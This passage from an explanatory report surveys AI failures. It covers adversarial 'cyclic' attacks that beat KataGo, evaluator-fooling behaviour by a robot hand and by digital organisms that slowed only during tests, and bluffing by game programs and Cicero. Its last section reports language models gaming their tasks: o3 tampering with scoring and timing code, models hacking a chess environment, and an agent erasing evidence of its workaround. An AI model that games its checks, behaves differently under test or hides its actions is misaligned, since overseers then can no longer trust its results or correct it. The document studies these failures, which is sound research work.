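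When Wang and colleagues repeated the training against the patched KataGo, they got an attacker with a different strategy. It places a small group in an area where KataGo is strong, and KataGo surrounds the group with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then surrounds the ring. The researchers call this the cyclic attack.

The drawing below shows an invented, simplified example of the final stage. X is KataGo, O is the attacker, and a dot is an empty point.

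```
     1 2 3 4 5 6 7 8
  A  . O O O O O O .
  B  O X X X X X X O
  C  O X O O O . X O
  D  O X O O O O X O
  E  O X X X X X X O
  F  . O O O O O O .
```

The ring and the group inside it share a single liberty, C6. If KataGo plays there, it captures seven stones and gains enough room to make the ring permanently safe. If the attacker plays there, it captures all 16 stones of the ring. Playing at C6 is urgent, but in positions like this KataGo tends to treat the ring as safe and play elsewhere.

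In real games, the last chance to save the ring usually comes several moves before the capture. Wang and colleagues describe one game in which KataGo, using 1,600 visits a move, estimated its chance of winning at above 90% before move 10. At move 20, the attacker began building a square of four stones that any good player would consider dead. From move 74, the attacker gradually surrounded the stones around that square. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved its ring and won by a huge margin with a simple move that someone who had played Go for a few months might have found. KataGo did not play it and had no chance of recovering in the remaining 109 moves.

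In games like this, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The table shows the results when the attacker uses 600 visits per move.

| KataGo version | KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patched | No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| Patched | 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| Standard | 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
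| Standard | 1,000,000 | 50 | 82% |
| Standard | 10,000,000 | 50 | 72% |

The last two figures are rough, since chance could shift a result based on 50 games by about 12 percentage points either way. At ten million visits, each move takes over an hour on a good home computer, so search alone is not a practical defence.

More search does help KataGo. In ten positions where it had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it found a winning move in eight when given 500,000. But an attacker that trains against more search learns to set traps that KataGo must look further ahead to see. The average gap between KataGo's last chance to avoid losing and the capture was 6.4 moves in games against an earlier attacker, and 8.4 when the final attacker beat KataGo playing with ten million visits. In five positions taken from games that KataGo had lost with a million visits a move, it did not find the right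 move even with a billion visits.

Training the cyclic attacker took 2,223 V100 GPU-days, which Wang and colleagues put at 14% of the computing used to train KataGo. An earlier version, trained with about half as much computing as the final attacker, already won 94% of games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

David Wu, KataGo's main developer, has suggested why rings cause trouble. To judge whether a group is safe, the network has to combine information about liberties from all its stones, and it may do this by passing counts from each stone to its neighbours. In a line of stones a count stops at the end, but in a ring it comes back round, and if the network can't distinguish it from new information, one liberty may be counted several times. In a comment on *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post, Wu wrote that this method would work in over 99.9% of cases, so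 training would put little pressure on the network to replace it. He was more than 70% confident that this explanation was roughly right.

Wang and colleagues found some support inside the network for the idea that KataGo counts liberties twice. They compared pairs of positions that differed by one or two stones. Only one position in each pair contained a closed ring, but the best move and the safety of every group were the same in both. KataGo's evaluations of the two positions often differed dramatically. A few channels in layer 26 also changed across the whole board, and later training on ring positions altered the same channels. These results suggest where the ring affects the network, but they don't establish that the network counts liberties twice.

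### Strong on average, weak at worst

One of the researchers, a Go novice, beat the cyclic attacker by 36.5 points with Black and 65.5 with White. The attacker also played more than 2,300 games against the public on a Go server, where it ranked around 17 kyu, a beginner's level. In these games its search predicted KataGo's moves instead of its opponent's, but the researchers doubt that better predictions would have made it much stronger.

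Elo ratings can't describe this situation. A 97.3% win rate against KataGo would put the attacker about 620 points above a program that beats every professional, yet the attacker loses to novices. The attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats novices, and novices beat the attacker, as in rock paper scissors. Some theorists had argued that such cycles should become rare among very strong players of real games.

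A match record measures average-case performance, while an attack measures worst-case performance. If $W(o)$ is a program's win rate against opponent $o$, and $d(o)$ is the share of its games played against that opponent, the two are

$$\text{average} = \sum_o d(o)\,W(o) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{worst} = \min_o W(o)$$

Suppose one in a thousand of KataGo's opponents is the cyclic attacker, and KataGo wins 2.7% of its games against that attacker and all of its games against everyone else. Its average win rate is then 99.9%, but its worst-case win rate is at most 2.7%, and a better attacker might lower it further. People had used KataGo for over three years before this attack and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the weakness.

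The attack sometimes worked against other superhuman Go programs too. Without retraining, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat either program. Wang argued online that such results would normally suggest a player of top professional strength, although the attacker "loses to a weak amateur (myself)".

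People were better than the attacking program at using the attack against other Go programs. Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the team, studied the attacker's games and then played without computer help. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server, a version of KataGo that the team had not set up. Pelrine also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, an advantage that would almost never let a human professional lose to anyone. Other players have since used rings to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and the Chinese program FineArt.

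### Training on the attack

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its self-play games started from positions in which a ring was forming. Wu spent several hours adding examples by hand, including near-identical groups with different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players found other kinds of ring.

This worked against the original attacker. By May 2023, KataGo playing without search won 94.1% of games against it. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the improved networks, and it began to win again. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) extended this work to later versions of KataGo.

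| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% |
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% |

In the gift attack, which does not use a ring, KataGo places a stone next to a lone stone of its own that the attacker can capture, and the attacker captures both. Normally KataGo could take one stone back, but here the superko rule forbids it because it would recreate an earlier position of the whole board. The exchange revives one of the attacker's dead groups and loses KataGo the game. KataGo had trained with the superko rule, and its input marks the moves that the rule forbids. Tseng and colleagues add that the gift would have gained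 KataGo nothing even without the rule.

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the gift attack and the newer cyclic attack to KataGo's training. By May the gift attacker won none of 200 games at 512 visits, and the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%. The researchers then trained their 2023 cyclic attacker for another 293 days of V100 time, less than 1% of the computing used to train the new network. It learned to build larger, longer rings and won most of its games.

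Positional training therefore rules out the simplest explanation, that KataGo failed only because its training had included no rings. KataGo then trained on many rings and learned to handle those kinds, but it didn't learn a rule that covered the next kind. A person who understands one cyclic attack can defend against all of them the same way, by capturing the group inside the ring in time.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

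Wu's examples were hand-picked and made up a tiny share of the training games. Tseng and colleagues tried a more thorough version, starting from the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker. In each round, they trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. Then they trained the attacker against the improved KataGo.

After nine rounds, KataGo nearly always beat the attackers it had trained against, provided it used at least a little search. But it had never trained against the ninth attacker, which the researchers trained against the final KataGo. That attacker won 59% of games when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits and 42% when it searched with 65,536. All nine attackers used rings, and the ninth used a very small group inside its ring. The rings differed in size and position, but those differences hardly matter to a human defender.

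The researchers also trained two attackers that were not part of the nine rounds. At 512 visits they won 81% and 91% of their games, but at 4,096 visits they won only 4% and 5%. The attacker that won 81% leaves many of its own stones in atari around a complicated ring. KataGo could save itself by capturing almost any of them, but it protects a connection in the ring instead and fills its own last liberty.

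A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's account of its own research, suggested that the newer attacks exploit a limited horizon. They might delay the disaster for so many moves that the network doesn't detect it and the search barely explores the moves leading to it. Wu replied that this attack was still a cyclic one. The two explanations are compatible, because when the network misjudges a ring, nothing directs the search towards the danger, and a longer delay makes the search less likely to find it by chance.

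The nine rounds show that KataGo needed more than a larger share of games against attackers. Ninety rounds, or more varied attackers, might still work. Each attacker started from the previous one, which may be why they all used the same basic strategy. The defence also weakened KataGo's ordinary play. At 4,096 visits, the original 2022 network beat the final defended one in 66% of games, though the defended network was still far stronger than any person.

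### A different kind of network

The programs that lost to rings all used convolutional networks, though those whose code is secret only probably did. A convolutional layer updates each point of the board from the points around it, so information crosses the board step by step. That fits Wu's explanation of how a count might travel round a ring. In a transformer, such as Leela's chess network, any part of the board can exchange information directly with any other.

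Tseng and colleagues therefore trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a transformer designed for images, using only games the program played against itself. They estimate that it reaches the level of the top human players at 32,768 visits and slightly exceeds it at 65,536. The program won two of three games against professionals and lost the other after misplaying a notoriously difficult opening.

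The original cyclic attacker, which had never played against a transformer, beat this program in 2.5% of games at 512 visits. After further training, the attacker won 78% of games at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program with the cyclic attack and found it the easiest of the defended programs to beat this way.

The researchers also built a position on an 11-by-11 board in which Black was winning but the transformer, with 512 visits, gave White a 79.9% chance of winning. When they swapped one stone to break the ring, that estimate dropped to 1.7%, which is strong evidence that the ring caused the error. The error on this smaller board also weakens the objection that the transformer's 16 layers were too few to process a full-sized board.

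The weakness therefore doesn't require convolution, although a much deeper transformer might avoid it. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) tested the cyclic attacker against a network that combines convolution with a transformer. Tseng and colleagues describe this network as more robust than a convolutional network of similar size, but still vulnerable. Part of Wu's explanation could also still be right, because a transformer might learn the same faulty way of counting if it rarely causes losses in ordinary games.

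### Why self-play is the main suspect

Idealised self-play leads to a strategy that no opponent can exploit. Real self-play falls short because a program plays only against opponents that share its mistakes. If both copies wrongly treat a ring of stones as safe, neither attacks it and the ring survives. The result doesn't reveal the mistake, which can therefore last through millions of games.

Results from the transformer's training fit this account. As self-play made the transformer stronger, it also became more vulnerable to the original cyclic attacker, as did a small convolutional network trained for comparison. If the weakness came from incomplete training, it should have shrunk.

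The evidence that self-play causes these weaknesses comes mostly from ruling out other causes, and Tseng and colleagues acknowledge that deep learning in general could be responsible. The defended versions of KataGo played against attackers or from attacked positions and still failed to learn a general rule about rings, so changing the opponents may be necessary but not sufficient. A direct test would be to train an equally strong Go program by a different method and attack it the same way.

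Two video-game programs suggest that the problem isn't limited to Go. OpenAI Five, which learned the team game Dota 2 mainly through self-play, beat the world champions in April 2019 and then played the public online, winning 99.4% of 7,257 games. It lost 42 games to 29 teams, so some teams beat it more than once. Repeated wins suggest an exploitable weakness, but so few losses are much weaker evidence than Pelrine's 14 wins in 15 games.

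DeepMind trained AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft II, partly against "exploiters", players trained to find weaknesses in the main players, much as Wang and colleagues' attackers did with KataGo. The developers used exploiters because ordinary self-play could cycle, with each new strategy beating the last but losing to an older one. They also restarted exploiters regularly, which encourages more varied attacks than continuing from the previous attacker. Wang and colleagues suggest that training with a population of players like this may make a system more robust, though it would take more computing. AlphaStar doesn't show whether this would protect a superhuman system, because it ranked above 99.8% of human players but was not clearly better than the very best.

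### Are these programs superhuman?

The title *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs* challenges the label "superhuman", which seems wrong for a program that a strong amateur can beat almost every time.

Pelrine beat KataGo repeatedly under normal conditions, using knowledge that anyone could learn, which refutes the claim that KataGo could beat any person. But his wins don't refute the claim that it chooses better moves than people in ordinary games. Professionals still learn from KataGo's moves, and a player who doesn't know about rings has almost no chance against it.

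Tseng and colleagues propose a standard that separates these claims. It involves an observer who knows everything about a game and can let a person of ordinary skill take over from the program for a few moves, without hinting why. A program is *human-robust* if no such intervention would reliably and intentionally produce a much better result. KataGo fails because an amateur who took over at the right moment would capture the group inside the ring. None of the defended programs passed either.

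Under this standard, a program could lose to a stronger one and still be human-robust, as long as a person could not have saved the game. The standard doesn't require the person to know when to step in. That would be the hard part in practice, because KataGo reports a 99% chance of winning while the ring is in danger.

### Did the defences raise the cost of attack?

Tseng and colleagues conclude that their defences made attacks harder but not impossible. The clearest support comes from results against the network from the nine rounds. An attacker that did well against the original KataGo at low search soon did well at high search too, but the two separately trained attackers stopped improving against the defended network while still winning almost no games at 4,096 visits.

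The evidence from KataGo's own training is less consistent. In 2023, Wang and colleagues roughly estimated that it would take 10,000 days of V100 time to reach a 90% win rate against that year's defended network at 4,096 visits. A year later, Tseng and colleagues reached 75% against a stronger network after about 3,700 days, including the training that the attacker had inherited. *Beyond the Board* (2024) describes attacks on the December 2023 network as harder, but the researchers won more often against the May 2024 network with much less additional training.

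The attacks also varied in how hard they were for a human to copy. Pelrine needed more than 20 tries to copy one cyclic attack against the December 2023 network at 512 visits. Copying the attack with larger rings took only three tries, even though KataGo used 4,096 visits.

Defending against a known attack takes relatively little compute. Over the nine rounds, the researchers used 282 V100-days to train the defender and 5,114 to train the attackers. They suggest finding attacks with less compute, so that a program can train against many more of them, or finding training methods that generalise better from each one. Another option is to let the program keep learning while it plays. All the attacks target a program that stays the same, so KataGo can lose to the same trick a thousand times in a row, whereas a human player would probably start to watch for it after a few losses.

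In May 2024, KataGo's developers began releasing larger and stronger networks. Tseng and colleagues did not attack them because they would have had to update their software. No one seems to have published a test of these networks against a newly trained attacker. Good results against the old attackers would be weak evidence of how the new networks perform in the worst case, since earlier versions of KataGo also beat the old attackers and then lost to new ones.

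## Systems that misled their evaluators without any model of them

The programs that beat KataGo learned to exploit a fixed opponent's mistakes, because training rewarded whatever won. If a person or an automated test decides what training rewards, a system can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes in the same way. In two well-known cases the result looked like deception, although the systems had no information about the people judging them.

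### A robot hand that only seemed to grasp

Some behaviour is easy to recognise but hard to define as a reward, such as a good backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents on such tasks by running three processes side by side:

1. The agent acts in a simulated world, and reinforcement learning adjusts it to earn more predicted reward.
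2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better clip in each pair.
3. A second network, the reward predictor, learns to assign rewards that agree with the person's choices.

If two clips have total predicted rewards $R_1$ and $R_2$, the predicted probability that the person prefers the first is

$$\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}$$

A two-point lead therefore corresponds to a predicted 88% chance that the person will prefer the first clip. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that an agent learned a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour to make.

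It also reports a failure in which a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead moved between the object and the camera, so it only appeared to be grasping the object. A flat video gives few clues about depth, so a hand in front of an object can look like a hand around it.

Suppose that early in training the hand grasps the object in one attempt out of 1,000 and happens to block the camera's view of it in 50 others. If people approve of both equally, 50 of the 51 attempts that earn a high reward are false grasps. The hand will therefore probably learn the false grasp first, and then it will have little to gain from learning the real one.

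The hand did not need to represent a viewer for this to happen. The agent trains on a score from the reward predictor, which models the judge only in that it predicts which clip a person will prefer. The predictor's training does not require it to represent the mistaken belief behind that preference.

Christiano and colleagues found that collecting new comparisons throughout training stops agents from exploiting errors in the reward predictor. That would not have helped here, because the predictor correctly predicted the choices of people who were mistaken about what they saw. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the judges estimate depth. It gives no figures for how often the hand only appeared to grasp the object before or after the change.

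### Organisms that stopped copying themselves during tests

The second case comes from *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018), a collection of researchers' first-hand accounts. Charles Ofria was studying digital organisms, which are small computer programs that copy themselves with occasional random mutations. Organisms that perform certain tasks run faster and so replicate faster.

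Ofria wanted to know how populations evolve to withstand harmful mutations. To study this separately from changes in replication speed, he had to stop the populations from evolving to replicate faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, his system paused to check how fast the new organism copied itself in a separate test environment. It eliminated any mutant that outpaced its parent.

Replication rates stayed level at first, as Ofria expected, and then began to rise. He found that the test environment always supplied the same inputs, and that the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They therefore passed the test, and they replicated quickly everywhere else. Some mutants happened to stop on those inputs, and the system spared them while eliminating equally fast mutants that didn't, so the behavior could evolve without any organism understanding what the test was for.

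Ofria then used the same random mix of inputs in the test as in the ordinary environment. This helped, but replication rates still rose because organisms evolved to perform the tasks only some of the time. An organism that performed a task half the time had a 50% chance of appearing slow in the test.

An invented example shows why this is an advantage. Suppose an ordinary organism doubles its numbers every hour, while one that performs the tasks half the time doubles three times every two hours. After ten hours, the ordinary organism has $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ descendants. The other has a 50% chance of being eliminated at the start, but if it survives and no later mutation triggers another test, it has $2^{15} = 32{,}768$. On average, it has 16,384 descendants, 16 times as many as the ordinary organism.

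The fix that worked was to track replication rates along each line of descent, without a separate test. Ofria eliminated any organism, as it ran, that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

### Misleading by selection and by intention

The hand and the organisms misled their judges through the same mechanism. Let $a(x)$ be what the judge sees of behaviour $x$, and $J$ the score the judge gives it. Selection acts on

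$$J(a(x))$$

An evaluator gives the same score to behaviours it can't tell apart, however different they are. Selecting on those scores therefore favours whatever looks good to the evaluator, whether or not anything in the system represents the evaluator. The evaluator need not be a person. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolutionary program that was given a faulty sorting program to repair. The test checked only whether the output was in order, and the repaired version passed by returning an empty list.

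The organisms were under more pressure to mislead their evaluators than the hand was. Real and false grasps earned the same approval, and the hand probably learned the false one because it was easier to find. A hand that had already learned to grasp properly would have gained nothing by switching. But an organism that replicated slowly only during tests would outcompete one that was slow everywhere, so selection favoured behaving differently during tests.

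A system misleads intentionally if it predicts that an action will give someone a false belief and chooses the action for that reason. One way to tell this from selection is to change what would fool the judge and see whether the behaviour changes at once. If someone moved the camera, a hand that represented the viewer's line of sight would move to the new spot, while one that had merely learned a rewarded position would keep going to the old one. OpenAI doesn't report such a trial, but Ofria in effect ran one when he changed the test inputs. The old response stopped working, and the population had to evolve a new one through further mutation and elimination.

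Some researchers think intention shouldn't matter to the definition of deception. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define it as systematically causing false beliefs in others to achieve something other than the truth. They don't require the system to have beliefs or goals, because behaviour that would count as deceptive in a person can do harm either way. A 2025 survey with the same main title bases its definition on signalling theory from studies of animal deception.

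These definitions are useful for deciding whether to trust a test result, but less useful for choosing a remedy. White lines were enough to correct the hand because it had no way to anticipate them. An agent that understood why its judges had added the lines could look for something else the judges couldn't see. Park and colleagues describe Ofria's organisms as playing dead "in order to avoid being detected by a safety test". The test was an experimental control unrelated to safety, and "in order to" suggests a purpose that the organisms did not need.

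### Why poker programs bluff

Some game-playing programs mislead their opponents regularly, and bluffing in poker is the clearest example. It follows from the pay-offs of the game.

Suppose there are 100 chips in the pot and one round of betting left. Ann is equally likely to have a hand that is certain to win or a worthless one, and Bob can't tell which. Ann may bet 100 chips. Bob can then fold, which gives Ann the pot, or call by matching the bet, after which the better hand wins everything. If Ann doesn't bet, the better hand wins the pot. Ann always bets with the strong hand, so her only decision is how often to bluff with the worthless one. The table shows her average winnings in chips.

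| Ann bluffs with | Bob always folds | Bob always calls |
|---|---|---|
| No worthless hands | 50 | 100 |
| Half of them | 75 | 75 |
| All of them | 100 | 50 |

If Ann never bluffs, Bob can hold her to 50 chips by folding whenever she bets. If she always bluffs, he can hold her to 50 by always calling. Bluffing with half of her worthless hands guarantees an average of 75 whatever Bob does. One bet in three is then a bluff. If $b$ is that share, Bob gains as much by calling bluffs as he loses by calling strong hands when

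$$200\,b = 100\,(1-b)$$

which gives $b = 1/3$. Bob's best reply is to call half the time. Neither player can now do better by changing strategy alone, which is the definition of a Nash equilibrium.

Ann could announce this strategy in advance without losing anything. Bob would then know that any bet has a one in three chance of being a bluff. He might still choose wrongly on a particular bet, but he would have no false belief about how Ann plays. The robot hand's trick, by contrast, would fail as soon as the judges knew about it and could check for it.

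Pluribus, a program from Facebook and Carnegie Mellon University, plays six-player no-limit Texas hold'em. Brown and Sandholm (2019) trained it through self-play, without human games. Before it acts, it calculates how likely it would have been to reach this point with each hand it could hold. This is, in effect, what someone who knew its strategy could infer from its bets. It then works out a balanced strategy for all of those hands and plays the action for the one it has.

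Pluribus played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time and won an average of 4.8 big blinds (compulsory opening bets) per 100 hands, after a correction for luck, with a standard error of 2.5. In two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy can't lose on average if the rules favour neither side. There is no such guarantee with six players, so the evidence that Pluribus plays well is its results.

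Pluribus plays a fixed strategy that takes no account of its opponents' habits or identities. Darren Elias, one of the professionals who played against it, called its use of mixed strategies its major strength, because most people can't randomise so consistently (Facebook AI, 2019). Popular Science's *Artificial intelligence can now dominate at the poker table* explains that the program doesn't treat a bluff as a lie. Its calculations don't distinguish lies from other bets, since it compares only what each action is likely to win.

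### Hidden pieces in Stratego

Stratego requires much more concealment than poker. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and tries to capture the other's flag. When two pieces meet, both players see what they are, and the higher rank usually wins. The spy is an exception because it can capture the 10, the strongest piece, by attacking it.

*Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder et al., 2022) describes DeepNash, a DeepMind program that learned through self-play to approximate an equilibrium. In one game, it chased an opponent's 8 with an unidentified scout, one of the weakest pieces, as a player might with the 10. The opponent took the scout for the 10, tried to capture it with a spy, and lost the spy. In another game, DeepNash moved its real 10 in a way that suggested a weaker piece, and the opponent lost an 8 by attacking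 it.

DeepNash's network maps the visible position and recent moves directly to probabilities for its next move, without searching ahead or explicitly modeling its opponent. Perolat and colleagues say they use words such as "deception" and "bluffing" because a human observer might naturally describe the play that way.

DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the website Gravon, but its play was not superhuman. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) points out that most top players had left Gravon by then. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, including games against most of the highest-ranked players it faced.

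Their own program, Ataraxos, is much stronger. It played 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion, winning 15, drawing 4 and losing 1. Niemeijer knew that the program would not adapt to him and had three weeks to look for weaknesses. The match was a less severe test than KataGo faced from attackers trained on thousands of games. Players who studied Ataraxos found its pieces hard to identify from their movements. It used some bluffs less often than people do and made others that people consider too risky.

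Ataraxos comes closer than DeepNash to modelling the player it misleads. A belief network predicts the opponent's hidden pieces, and the program then searches by playing out possible continuations, using its own move network for both sides. But the belief network was trained on Ataraxos's games against itself, so its predictions fit an opponent who plays like Ataraxos. When Sokota and colleagues replaced these predictions with ones based on random play, the program lost about 70 Elo points. When they removed the search entirely, it lost about 120. Both figures are uncertain by several tens of points, but the move network evidently plays well without an explicit model of the opponent.

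### Did Cicero lie?

Players mislead each other through bets in poker and moves in Stratego, but in Diplomacy they can also lie in words. Seven players compete for territory in Europe, negotiating in private and then submitting their moves at the same time. Promises aren't binding, so alliances often end in betrayal.

Meta's Cicero combines a planner that chooses moves with a language model that writes messages based on those moves. In an online league, it scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of those who played more than one game. Meta's researchers trained it on a "truthful" subset of their data and described it as largely honest and helpful to the players it talked to.

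Park and colleagues dispute this description, using transcripts from Meta's own experiment. In one game, Cicero played France and agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea. It then promised England that it would defend them if anyone invaded the North Sea. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Another time, after a ten-minute technical failure, Cicero explained its absence by saying it had been on the phone with its girlfriend.

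One defence is that Cicero's promises matched its plans when it made them, and that its plans later changed. Park and colleagues reply that this can't explain the French case, because Cicero had agreed on the attack before it reassured England. This is their best evidence, though the order of the messages doesn't prove which moves Cicero was planning when it wrote to England. Comparing the message with the moves Cicero was planning at the time would be a more direct test. The girlfriend message is false, but a language model trained on people's conversations can produce a typical human excuse without any scheme.

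Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, separate broken commitments from lies. If $A$ is the set of moves a player finally submits, a promise to make move $m$ is a broken commitment when

$$m \notin A$$

This can be checked from the messages and moves, but it also covers honest changes of plan. Whether a message is a lie depends on what the sender believed, so the researchers had human players label their own messages as truthful or deceptive.

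In two dozen games of Diplomacy with people, Cicero won nearly all of them but was less deceptive and less persuasive than the human players, who could reliably tell that it was a machine. In another 180 games, seven copies of Cicero played each other, and only three could send messages. Sending meaningful messages instead of random ones gained those three at most 0.2 territories on average, too little to distinguish from zero, while playing France instead of Russia gained 2.8. People may be easier to influence than copies of Cicero, but these results don't fit Park and colleagues' description of Cicero as "an expert liar". Cicero did send misleading messages, but it won mainly through its choice of moves.

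### Which parts of deception were present

A person who deceives an examiner usually creates a false impression, has some idea of what the examiner believes, has a reason to mislead, and behaves differently when the examiner is watching. None of these systems clearly met all four conditions.

| System | False impression | Model of the one misled | What made misleading pay | Change when tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
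| Robot hand | Of a grasp | None needed; a separate network predicted approval | Judges rewarded appearances | None reported |
| Digital organisms | Of slow replication | None | The test eliminated fast replicators | Yes, in response to the test's inputs |
| Pluribus | Of a strong or weak hand | What an informed opponent could infer | Winning chips | None |
| DeepNash | Of a piece's rank | None explicit | Winning the game | None reported |
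| Ataraxos | Of a piece's rank | Guesses about hidden pieces and likely replies | Winning the game | None reported |
| Cicero | Of its plans | Predictions of other players' moves | Winning territory | None reported |

Only the organisms are known to have behaved differently when tested, and they had no model of anyone. A change in behaviour under test therefore does not by itself show that a system understands that people are testing it, even if the system is a language model that can recognise tests. The programs that made the most elaborate calculations about others made them about their opponents. Pluribus would bluff in the same way whether or not its developers were watching, because its strategy depends on the cards and the betting.

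## What the cases share, and which findings recur in general-purpose models

| Case | Superhuman? | What happened | What revealed it | Did more capability or training help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat race | Outscored people but didn't finish | Circled for points | Watching it | No; training rewarded circling |
| Merging traffic | No | Stopped a car to raise the average speed | A separate measure of the true goal | No; larger networks caused it |
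| CoinRun | No | Ran past the coin | Moving the coin | Only training with the coin elsewhere |
| AlphaGo, game four | Yes | Answered move 78 badly | Losing the game | Probably; KataGo would have kept the lead |
| Leela's evaluations | Yes | Contradicted each other | Consistency checks | More search helped slowly |
| Leela without search | No | Dropped solutions it had found | Puzzles with known answers | Yes, with enough search |
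| KataGo | Yes | Lost rings of stones | Training an attacker | Partly; new attacks still won |
| Robot hand | No | Only seemed to grasp an object | Not reported | No; clearer video did |
| Digital organisms | Not comparable | Replicated slowly only during tests | Rising replication rates outside the test | No; they evolved past a better test |
| Sokoban network | No | Learned to plan | Probes and edits to its memory | Not a failure |

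Researchers found nearly all the failures because they could check the system's behaviour against something other than its own score or estimate. In the boat race, they could see whether the boat finished the course. KataGo's estimates showed an almost certain win until its opponent captured its ring of stones. This pattern partly reflects selection, because researchers can only write about failures they notice. The table leaves out any failures they missed because they had no known answer to check against.

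The cases differ most in whether more search or training would have helped. More search corrects some of Leela's errors, but more training would only have made the boat circle more efficiently. The cases also differ in how hard the failure was to find. The boat's circling was obvious, while KataGo's weakness went unnoticed for years.

### Cheating on tasks

Specification gaming has recurred in language models more clearly than any other failure in the table. In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems on programming and AI-research tasks, reported results for an early version of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on one large set of tasks. On another set, where it could read the whole scoring program, it cheated in about 30% of runs. It eventually cheated in every run of one of those tasks.

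One task was to write a fast program for a graphics processor. o3's program found the correct answer, which the scoring code had already calculated, and returned it. It also interfered with the timing so that the program seemed to run almost instantly.

METR found some of the cheating by looking for suspiciously high scores. This couldn't work on tasks where honest runs also reach the maximum score, so for those METR had another model read the transcripts. When METR tried both methods on the same runs of an earlier model, each missed cheating that the other caught. The true rates may therefore be considerably higher.

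METR contrasts o3 with the CoastRunners boat. The boat's agent had no information about what its designers wanted, so it couldn't distinguish gaming the score from playing as intended. METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan for the graphics-processor task followed the user's intention, and o3 answered "no" every time, though it reliably answered "yes" on some other tasks. A correct answer afterwards doesn't prove that o3 represented the user's intention while it worked. But OpenAI shared some of o3's private reasoning with METR, and it also contained plans to cheat.

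METR tried four additions to the prompt of one task, with 20 runs for each, and they made little difference. Telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect. When METR presented the task as helping scientists with research that had real-world consequences, o3 still planned to cheat in 14 of 20 runs. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from about 50% to 85%, and METR concedes that the scenario was contrived. METR knows of only one person who cheated like this on its tasks, although people earned more for higher scores. People apparently didn't see the tasks as puzzles in which any solution counts, but o3 may have.

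In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Bondarenko and colleagues at the research group Palisade told language models to beat the chess engine Stockfish and gave them access to the computer running the game. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to tamper with the game in 37% of its attempts and won that way in 6%. DeepSeek R1 also tried without any hint, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so only after the researchers told them that normal play wouldn't work. It is debatable whether this broke the rules, since the researchers asked the models to win, not to play good chess.

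Stockfish could not have cheated like this, however badly it was losing, because it can only choose legal moves. The language models played chess far worse than Stockfish, but they could do more than choose legal moves, and they knew enough about computers to cheat.

Results from 2026 are mixed. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the highest cheating rate METR had recorded for any public model in one standard set-up. OpenAI then tested whether models facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target they had permission to work on. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra in none. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable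 in other settings.

In Pan and colleagues' experiments, larger networks trained on the same flawed reward often did worse at the intended task. The figures for language models don't show whether that pattern holds, because developers change the training as well as the model's size.

Some agents have also hidden what they did. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises a study of the strongest internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Futurism's *Rogue's Gallery* describes two incidents from that study. In one, an Anthropic agent cheated on a task although its instructions forbade workarounds. In the other, an OpenAI agent ignored an instruction to use particular software, then added code to erase the evidence of how it had reached its answer.

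The narrow cases gave researchers reason to expect that training would exploit flaws in a score, but not that a system would exploit a flaw even when it could explain that its user wouldn't want it to.

### Weaknesses that attackers can find

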